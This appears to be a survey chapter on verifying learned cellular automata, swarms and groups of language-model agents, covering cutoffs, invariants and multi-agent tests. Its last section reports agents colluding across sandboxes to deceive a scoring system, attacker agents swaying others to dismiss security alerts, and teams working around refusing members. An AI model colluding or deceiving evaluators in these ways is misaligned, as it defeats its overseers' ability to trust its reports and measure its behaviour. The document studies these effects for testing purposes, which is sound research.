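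The intended rule is correct because it conserves the product. Each unit in row i and column j counts as 2ⁱ⁺ʲ. Moving a unit diagonally leaves i + j unchanged, and a carry replaces two units with one that counts twice as much, so the total stays equal to the product. When the grid stops changing, only the first column contains 1s, and it gives the product in binary.

Good single-step results from a sample are weaker evidence. Wei trained five other networks on the same steps and reports that all of them reached 100% single-step accuracy but failed when run repeatedly on larger problems. The 100% figure can't be right for one of them, which takes only the cell itself as input, because the cell's next value also depends on its neighbours. Three of the others were transformers, which take the whole grid as input, so a larger grid gives them inputs unlike any in training.

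Rounding also preserves wrong values. When Wei reduced the network to 81 parameters, seven of ten models failed, mostly because they put carries in the wrong place.

This design also requires more knowledge in advance. Wei generated the correct next state for every training example, so the network had to copy a known algorithm. Zhechev and Walas specified only the sums, and their adders developed the carry wave without seeing intermediate steps. Rounding the states of those adders after training would change their rule and require repeating all the tests.

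### Stopping when the state repeats

In a related design, from *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026), each cell holds a symbol from a finite set. At each step, the network scores every possible symbol for a cell, and the cell takes the one with the highest score. The run ends when a step leaves every cell unchanged.

Wei trained an adder of this kind, with 99 parameters, on 16-bit numbers and tested it on numbers of up to a million bits. It got every tested sum right. A random million-bit sum took 22 steps, while adding 1 to a binary number made of a million 1s took 1,000,001 steps, because the carry had to cross the whole row. With a fixed limit of 128 steps, the adder would have finished the first sum but not the second.

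If the rule is deterministic, such a stop proves that the answer will last. As with the lizard circuit, each configuration determines the next, so once a configuration repeats exactly, the grid will go through the same states forever. In the simplest case, the grid stops changing. If it enters a longer cycle, we need to check the output at every step of one full cycle.

The comparison must include every channel. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay fixed and that nothing damages the grid. A program can look for cycles without storing the whole run by saving the configuration at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, overwriting the previous save each time, and comparing each new configuration with the saved one.

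Discrete states make exact repeats possible, but one may not occur soon. Wei used the same design to learn Rule 110, which can keep changing for a very long time. If the network reads only three cells, we can check all eight table entries instead of waiting for a repeat.

For continuous states, a small change between steps is much weaker evidence that the grid has settled. Wei's web summary of the adder work describes a different stopping test, in which a run ends when no value changes by more than a small tolerance. A value that moves by 0.0001 per step would pass this test with a tolerance of 0.001, yet it could move by 1 over the next 10,000 steps.

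Contrary to another argument in the summary, keeping every value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function does not ensure that the grid settles, because bounded values can still oscillate. For example, if a cell follows x′ = σ(5 − 10x), where σ is the sigmoid, it ends up alternating between about 0.007 and 0.993.

Kvalsund et al. found oscillations in all three of their gecko models. One moved in a simple cycle, and the other two seemed to combine several frequencies without ever repeating exactly. Small disturbances appeared to die out, so the pictures may be very stable, but we can't prove it by waiting for an exact repeat.

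With a random mask, the same configuration can have many possible successors. But if the rule proposes no change for any cell, the configuration is permanent, whichever cells the mask selects.

Checking only the average can miss instability. Suppose that at each step a cell keeps its value or multiplies it by −1.5, with equal probability. Its average is multiplied by (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 at every step and quickly approaches zero, although the size of the actual value never falls. Zuo and colleagues derived an exact test for linear rules that accounts for this variation. In their simulations, it correctly classified four cases that a test of the average misclassified as stable.

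### A test procedure

For a learned rule that computes an answer on a fixed grid, we can combine these checks as follows:

1. Write down the exact version of the rule, including its edges, masks and rounding, and state which inputs, layouts and running times the claim covers.
2. If the cells have discrete states, compare the rule with the intended one on every neighbourhood that can occur.
3. Test every input if possible. Otherwise, add difficult cases, such as the longest carry chains, to a random sample.
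4. If the rule uses random masks, repeat each input with different masks.
5. Continue well past the trained horizon and check the answer at every step, not only the last.
6. Look for an exact repeat of the whole configuration or, with random masks, a configuration in which no cell would change. If neither occurs, report the last step tested as the limit of the evidence.
7. Repeat the long runs with leftover hidden values, damage and any other layouts that the claim covers.

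## Proving a property for any number of cells or agents

Parameterised verification means proving a property for every number of identical components at once. A rule that works on three grid sizes may fail on a fourth, just as an adder that passes every eight-bit test may fail on nine-bit numbers. Testing one size after another will eventually find a failure if there is one, but if every size works, the testing never ends.

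The individual tests also soon become too slow. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, used a program that explores every possible run of a small swarm. It took 15 seconds with three robots and 197 seconds with five, and it ran out of time with seven.

### Why no method works for every system

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that parameterised verification is undecidable in general. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues explain in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that researchers usually prove such results using a two-counter machine, a program that can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether a counter is zero. With suitable encoding, such a machine can carry out any computation.

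One component runs the program, and n others store the counters. For example, the number of components in a certain state can represent the value of the first counter. No counter can exceed n after n steps, so n + 1 components are enough to simulate n steps. If we count stopping as a failure, some system size fails exactly when the program eventually stops. An algorithm for parameterised verification would therefore also solve the halting problem.

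As with Kari's theorems, a proof for one particular rule may still be possible. But the problem remains undecidable even for identical processes that pass a single token around a ring in one direction, if the token carries at least one bit of information.

Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer (2019), in *On the Verification of Livelock-Freedom and Self-Stabilization on Parameterized Rings*, study systems closer to cellular automata. Each process is deterministic, has a fixed number of states and reads only its own state and that of the process before it. No algorithm can decide for every such rule whether rings of all sizes reach a correct configuration from every start. This is still true if all processes update together.

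### Local invariants

Suppose a ring under Rule 184, where a car moves right into an empty cell, starts with no two cars in adjacent cells. We can prove that no two cars ever become adjacent by looking at one pair of neighbouring cells. The pair's next states depend only on those two cells and the cell on either side, a window of four cells. Eight of the 16 possible windows contain no adjacent 1s:

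| Window now | Middle two cells at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 00 |
| 0001 | 00 |
| 0010 | 00 |
| 0100 | 01 |
| 0101 | 01 |
| 1000 | 10 |
| 1001 | 10 |
| 1010 | 10 |

None of the eight cases produces 11, so the ring still has no adjacent cars after one step. The same argument applies to every later step. The eight checks don't depend on the size of the ring, so the result holds for every ring of at least four cells.

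A property of this kind is called an inductive invariant, meaning that if it holds now, the rule ensures that it also holds at the next step. Some true properties are not inductive. For instance, our rings never contain a block of exactly two cars, 0110, because they never contain adjacent cars. But a direct check of this weaker property fails, because the row 001110 doesn't contain 0110, yet its middle four cells become 0110 at the next step. We have to prove the stronger property that no two cars are adjacent. For a learned rule, finding a stronger property that works may be the hardest part.

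Local checks can also show that a ring never gets stuck in a wrong configuration. In an example from Ebnenasir and Klinkhamer, each process holds 0, 1 or 2, and no two neighbouring values should add up to 2. A process changes from 2 to 1 if its predecessor holds 0, from 1 to 2 if its predecessor holds 1, and from 0 to 1 if its predecessor holds 2. These three cases cover every pair that adds up to 2, so at least one process can act in any wrong configuration, whatever the size of the ring.

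The ring could still keep changing forever without becoming correct, which researchers call a livelock. This example has no livelocks, but ruling them out is the part of the problem that no algorithm can solve for every rule.

### Cutoffs

A system size c is a cutoff for a property if, whenever the property holds at every size up to c, it also holds at every larger size. With a cutoff of 5, for example, we need to check only sizes up to 5. To prove that c is a cutoff, researchers show that c components can reproduce all the behaviour relevant to the property in any larger system.

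Bloem and colleagues report cutoffs between 2 and 5 for rings in which processes pass a token that carries no information. The exact number depends on the property, but not on what the processes do. In another kind of system, where a process can check only whether some other process is in a given state, the cutoff is the number of states per process plus two. This gives a cutoff of 6 for processes with four states, but 258 for processes with eight bits, which have 256 states.

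The property can also determine the cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that act either one at a time or all together. For these systems, the cutoff is the number of agents that the property refers to, so a claim about any two robots can be checked with only two robots. This holds only for properties that don't use "at the next step". If agents take turns, n agents need n steps to act once each, so whether a step-counting property holds could depend on the number of agents.

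Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, consider identical agents that meet in pairs and change state. They ask whether all the agents can get from a starting state to a final state. If n agents can do this and n + 1 agents can too, so can any number from n² upwards, because we can divide them into groups of n and n + 1 and let each group finish separately. For example, if three agents can do it and four can, so can 11, in groups of three, four and four.

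Some systems have no cutoff. Suppose agents can reach the final state only when two in the starting state meet and move there together. Then all the agents can finish if there is an even number of them, but one is always left behind if the number is odd. A cellular automaton that should turn a ring into alternating 0s and 1s has the same problem, because the pattern fits only rings of even length.

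Horn and Sangnier proved that an algorithm can decide whether a cutoff exists for these crowds, but if one agent is a leader with its own rules, the running time can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. For crowds without a leader, *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols Is Easy* (Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm, although the cutoff itself may be exponentially large.

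### Abstraction and SMT methods

Counter abstraction describes a swarm without recording exactly how many agents are in each state. In the version by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, the model follows a few agents individually and records only which states the others occupy, so a swarm of any size has a finite description. When an agent leaves a state, the model allows both for the state now being empty and for other agents still being in it.

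Every run of a real swarm corresponds to a run of the abstract model, so if the model never breaks a requirement, no real swarm does. But the model also contains runs that no real swarm could have, such as one in which three agents enter a state and a thousand leave it, so a failure in the model may never happen in a real swarm.

Counting agents also loses information about which agents are adjacent. This doesn't matter when any two agents can meet, but it does in a cellular automaton. On a ring, 0101 and 0011 both have two cars, but the cars are adjacent only in 0011. In *All for the Price of Few*, Abdulla, Haziza and Holík instead look at a fixed number of processes at a time, including processes arranged in rings or trees, and detect cutoffs during the check. The four-cell windows for Rule 184 are a simple example of the same approach.

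Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, check safety without needing a cutoff. Their method uses an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver to formulas about objects such as numbers and arrays. The method starts with a formula for the bad states and works backwards to find the states that could lead to them, without fixing the number of agents. If it reaches a starting state, the system is unsafe for some number of agents. If it runs out of new states first, the system is safe for every number.

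An example with robots attacking a position defended by a cannon illustrates the problem. The attackers must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one with a pulse and fire at the other, and each blast destroys at least one robot there. A lone attacker can't get through, but if two arrive together, one may survive the blast and reach the target. Someone who tested only one attacker would therefore wrongly conclude that the position is safe.

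This method gives exact answers, but only about whether a bad state is reachable. It can't prove, for example, that a swarm will eventually gather. It may also run forever unless the agents' rules and the bad states meet a condition that Felli and colleagues call locality.

### Two swarm algorithms

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied counter abstraction to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep robots together using short-range radio. Each robot starts in forward mode and is connected if enough other robots are within range.

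| Mode | If connected | If not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Keeps going | Turns around and switches to coherence mode |
| Coherence | Turns left or right at random and switches to forward mode | Keeps going |

The robots moved on a 5×5 grid with joined edges and had a range of one cell. The threshold for being connected was 2, which must include the robot itself, because the researchers treat two robots within range of each other as connected. The property required every robot to know that it will be connected infinitely often.

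Earlier work had found that the property fails for three robots, but it might still have held for a larger swarm. The program took about nine minutes to establish that 3 is a cutoff, so the property also fails for every larger swarm.

The failure starts with all three robots in the same cell. Two go east and one goes west. After one step, the lone robot is two cells from the others and out of range, so it turns around and follows them. All three travel east at the same speed, so the lone robot never catches up. A larger swarm can fail in the same way if the extra robots go east with the first two.

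The proof covers any number of robots, but only in an arena of 25 cells. A cellular automaton usually presents the opposite problem, because the grid itself grows. The model also allows several robots to share a cell and has no collision avoidance. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), Schupp, Leofante and colleagues object that such models leave out the robots' physical motion, which may cause unexpected behaviour. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes an approach that combines model checking with simulations and real robots.

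In a second study, *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a property emergent if it holds for every swarm from some size upwards. Their procedure for checking this always finds a size from which the property either holds for every swarm or fails for every swarm. The result cannot keep alternating between odd and even swarm sizes, because the robots detect which actions occur nearby but not how many robots perform them.

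Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the Beta algorithm as their example, again on a 5×5 grid. The property is that every robot knows the swarm will eventually form a single cluster and stay connected forever. The procedure gave a size of 16, and they conclude that the property fails for all swarms of 16 or more robots.

This example is weaker than the first. They write that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, but they don't report running one, and their program for the alpha algorithm had timed out at seven. They also set the algorithm's threshold β to 0. As they describe the rule, a robot turns back when fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect a robot it has just lost contact with, so at β = 0 no robot ever turns back. We can therefore learn little from the result about the algorithm with a working threshold.

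### Building blocks that stabilise

Another approach is to design systems from parts that are known to work together. Aggregate computing is a way to program many devices that communicate with their neighbours. Jacob Beal, Mirko Viroli and other researchers developed building blocks for it that are self-stabilising, meaning they reach the correct result from any starting state. They also proved that combinations of these blocks stabilise under certain conditions.

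One such block measures each cell's distance from a source. The source always sets its value to 0, and every other cell takes the smallest value among its neighbours and adds 1. The cells can start with any non-negative whole numbers. After one step, the source holds 0 and every other cell holds at least 1. After two steps, the source's neighbours hold 1 and all cells further away hold at least 2. In general, after t steps, every cell at a distance less than t from the source has the correct value, and the others hold at least t. If the furthest cell is at distance L, the whole grid is correct after L + 1 steps.

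A second block can use these distances to spread a message, with each cell copying the message of its neighbour closest to the source. At first the distances may be wrong and the messages meaningless. Once the distances settle, the correct message moves outwards by one cell per step and replaces whatever was there, so the combination settles within 2L + 1 steps. We don't need to examine the two blocks' joint states, because the second block recovers from any state that the first one's early errors cause.

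The source, the message and the connections between cells must eventually stop changing, and every cell must keep updating. There must also be a source, because without one the distances grow forever.

Feedback between blocks can break the guarantee. Suppose one block copies its input and another inverts its input. Each settles in one step if its input is constant. But if we connect them in a loop and update both together, their outputs cycle through 00, 01, 11 and 10 and never settle. The proofs in aggregate computing therefore allow feedback only in particular forms.

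### When checking the parts is enough

In assume-guarantee reasoning, we prove that each part behaves correctly as long as its neighbours do, and then check that the neighbours guarantee what it assumes. This is valid for Rule 184, although it may look circular. Each pair of cells relies only on what its neighbours guarantee at the current step, so no pair can be the first to go wrong.

The same reasoning can fail when the guarantee is that something will eventually happen. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each is programmed to let the other go first. Each robot will get through if the other does, but both wait forever.

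Checking each part separately is enough to prove a local property if the rule preserves it in every allowed window, as with adjacent cars. It can also be enough for a global property if the interaction is restricted, for example to blocks connected in a chain, or if each part's assumptions follow from guarantees that the other parts have already met. None of these conditions holds for density classification, because each cell's correct final state depends on which state is in the majority across the whole ring, and no local window shows that.

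### Applying this to neural rules

Recent work on neural agents mostly proves properties for a fixed number of them. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for systems of one or more neural agents with memory. The method can prove properties over unlimited time, but not for an unlimited number of agents. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes an earlier method for agents that perceive with a neural network and choose actions with ordinary control logic. That method turns checking a property into an optimisation problem with a fixed list of variables, so each check applies to only one specific number of agents.

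Random behaviour makes verification difficult even without neural networks. Lomuscio and Pirovano show in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that verifying a property for any number of randomly behaving agents is undecidable in general, and they give a procedure that solves some cases. No published proof seems to cover a standard NCA on grids of every size.

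Local invariants may be the easiest method to transfer, especially to logic gate networks. The next states of two adjacent cells in a square grid depend on 12 cells. In the checkerboard circuit of Miotti and colleagues, those 12 cells hold 96 bits, which allow too many combinations to list. But a SAT solver would need only two copies of the 22-gate circuit, or 44 gates, while encoding a single run on the training grid would take 22 gates × 256 cells × 20 steps = 112,640 gates. A successful check would also apply to larger grids and any number of steps, although someone would first have to find a useful invariant.

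For a standard NCA, we could try to prove that every channel always stays between two limits, such as −1 and 1. We would only need to check one network on one neighbourhood of nine cells, or 144 numbers, and show that if all nine cells are within the limits, the central cell is still within them after its update. The masks can't push a value outside the limits, because they can only restore the cell's old values or set them to zero. The result would hold on every grid, for every sequence of random choices.

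There is no particular reason to expect a trained rule to pass this test. To pass, the network must never increase a channel that is already at its upper limit, for any combination of neighbours, including combinations that never occur in practice. Clipping the values keeps them within the limits but doesn't show that the picture persists.

An NCA that grows from a seed has something similar to a cutoff because the living mask clears cells with no living cell in their neighbourhood. Suppose no cell in the two outermost rows or columns on any side is ever alive during a run. The outermost cells then stay at zero, and any cells beyond them would too. The run would be the same on every larger grid if the random mask made the same choices for the cells the grids share.

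Tests on one grid can therefore cover all larger grids for the same number of steps, as long as the living cells stay away from the border. If the rule is deterministic, a single run is enough. If it uses a random mask, the error rate on the tested grid also applies to larger grids, except in runs where the pattern gets too close to the border. The argument doesn't cover additional seeds, or patterns that keep spreading until they reach the edge of any grid.

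## Checking groups of AI agents

Many AI agents run on large language models. Each receives text, such as a task and messages from other agents, and produces text that a program turns into an action. When many agents run on the same model and react to one another, they all follow the same learned rule, just as the cells of a cellular automaton share one rule. But the agents' rule is far too large to read, and Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) note in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* that researchers can only infer it from behaviour. An agent can also carry a long history, and two agents on the same model may have different roles or tools.

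This makes proofs difficult. Assume-guarantee reasoning, for instance, would need a proven guarantee for each agent. Developers therefore rely on tests, usually of one agent at a time.

### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a game in which two agents, drawn at random from a population, each choose a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions but doesn't mention the population. Most experiments used 24 agents and ten single-letter names.

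The agents agreed on one name within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even though any letter would have worked equally well.

To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from 50%. The average over the likely memories was 48.7% after one interaction and 56.3% after two. The table shows where the preference for M came from.

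| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing Q next if M and Q swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Played Q, partner played M | Both played M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Both played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Both played M | Both played M | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If an agent treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal. M's percentage is higher in all four rows, and the first row, where both attempts failed, accounts for nearly four-fifths of the overall preference for M.

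Repetition then amplifies the bias. Agents meet M slightly more often, so they succeed with M more often, and an agent almost always keeps a name that has just succeeded. A test with an empty memory can't reveal the bias, because it appears only after certain histories. Testers can still find it in a single agent by giving that agent the memories in the table.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also took populations that had settled on one name and added committed agents, which always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

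Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data probably includes research on such games, so the agents may have reproduced a known result. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that reproducing a known result wouldn't explain why initially unbiased agents favour a particular name, or why a minority can overturn it. The dispute matters less to a checker, because the test with an empty memory fails to predict the favoured name whatever the cause.

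### A rule table for a language model

With two names and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent has 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. In a follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's probability of choosing each name for each memory, which produced a rule table of probabilities. Populations simulated from the table alone closely matched runs with the actual model.

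Interaction could strengthen or reverse the preference that agents had individually, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, but this size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test of 24 agents could therefore be misleading about a larger group. The researchers used the table to study populations too large to run directly.

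But the table soon becomes too long. With ten names instead of two, there are about 10 billion possible memories, and nobody can list all the messages that agents might exchange in ordinary language.

Sometimes a short formula can replace the table. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between opinions A and B. The agents had no memory. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing A followed

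P(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's own bias towards A.

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time. But if 96.5% of the group supports B (m = −0.93), an agent chooses A only 3.5% of the time, so B keeps its majority even though every agent leans towards A. If h is raised to 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 77% of the time, and the formula predicts that any majority for B will disappear.

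De Marzo and colleagues tested such predictions on 20 pairs of opinions per model, starting with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. The formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned to the favoured side. With Gemma 3 27B, a group could get stuck on the disfavoured side for more than 60% of the pairs. The researchers call this misalignment, but here the word means only that a group holds an opinion contrary to its own bias, which need not be harmful.

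### Where invented histories were not enough

The same approach worked less well in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026). In the experiment, 12 agents met in pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, earning points if their choices matched. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor log record was missing or late. A single agent dismissed the missing-record alert with probability 0.388 and the late-record alert with probability 0.345. In groups, agents dismissed the late-record alert more often, and the gap between the two grew from 0.043 to 0.28.

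Magistrali and Shani also gave a single agent invented memories, varying how many of its partners had dismissed the alert, in what order, and what the agent itself had done. A forecast based on its answers overestimated the group's dismissal rate for the second alert by 0.18.

Logs of normal group behaviour gave a much better forecast. From these, the researchers calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its last five partners did. Suppose k of the N agents are attackers that always dismiss, and the others dismiss at rate m. The chance that a partner dismisses is then approximately

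φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N

We treat the five memories as independent, as in a mean-field estimate, to get the probability of each d for a given m. The forecast is the value of m that equals the average of g(d) over these probabilities.

The measured rates were 0.606, 0.658 and 0.685 with two, four and five attackers, and every forecast was within 0.008 of the measured rate. The rates are so close together that guessing 0.65 every time would also have met the researchers' tolerance of 0.05, though with errors of up to 0.044.

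When an explicit rule prohibited dismissal, the single-agent test closely predicted how the six honest agents would respond to six attackers that gave no reasons. When the attackers added persuasive arguments, dismissals rose and the forecast from the logs was 0.039 too low, because g(d) depends on the number of dismissals but not on what the attackers say.

### Teams that share out the work

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on ten business proposal tasks and two software tasks, all involving a conflict between profit and ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics.

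Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Excluding refusals reduced their advantage only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human ratings of 74 proposals also showed this advantage.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of ethical limits on the whole task. A tester could examine this by giving one agent only that part. Second, when some agents refused to participate, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Testing one agent would show the refusal but not how the rest of the team worked around it.

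Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had to choose between two options. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

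Coordination did not always make results worse. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found some that the other missed.

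Multiplying the agents' individual success rates can also predict a group's success rate. In one test in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), a team of ten succeeded only if every agent gave the right final answer. Each agent was right 96% of the time, so the team would succeed 66.5% of the time (0.96¹⁰) if the agents' errors were independent. The measured rate was 68.9%, which shows that the errors were roughly independent. But the 96% was measured in groups of ten, so the result doesn't show that testing agents alone would have predicted the team's success. For another model, Muse Spark 1.1, each agent's accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points between groups of two and groups of ten.

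A fair comparison also has to run the single agents for as long as the group. Fadel and colleagues had 25 agents discuss contested political questions for ten rounds and measured the variance of their opinions. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variance than the same agents working alone. But the agents working alone, which reread only their own earlier replies, also lost 44% of their variance on average. Comparing the groups only with their own first round would have made all of the loss look like an effect of interaction.

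### Group tests or better single-agent tests

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the general case that groups of agents need their own evaluations. The risks it describes include failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion, all of which involve at least two agents. In an example from Anthropic, agents competed to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. One agent checking a queue frequently does little harm, but many agents did so, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. Group behaviour has also caused trouble outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation in separate sandboxes had worked together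 for days to deceive the scoring system.

The other position is that better single-agent tests could cover much of the gap if they included the messages an agent would get from other agents. The naming game supports this, since the hidden bias showed up in one agent after two remembered interactions. Such tests cost less than running whole groups, and testers can use a measured response to simulate groups of many sizes. Agents on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. If one agent checks a queue 30 times a second, a tester can calculate the load that a thousand copies would put on it.

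It is hard to know which messages to include. The researchers could list every possible memory in the naming game, but they can't in most real tasks, and the messages depend on what the group has already done. Magistrali and Shani's invented memories led to a large error even though each interaction offered only two choices.

Group tests have a similar weakness, because each one covers only one arrangement of the agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order of the agents changed approval rates by up to 59 percentage points for one small Llama model. A group may also behave differently with more members, as in the naming game.

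The two kinds of test can be combined. A tester can run a small group, record the messages, and give edited versions to single agents, for example with a false report added or an objection removed. The recorded responses can then help predict how larger groups will behave. Magistrali and Shani used their logs from 12 agents to predict average dismissal rates in groups of 24 and 48 to within 0.05. Their forecasts tended to be slightly too high and covered only one task, one model and groups in which any two agents could meet.
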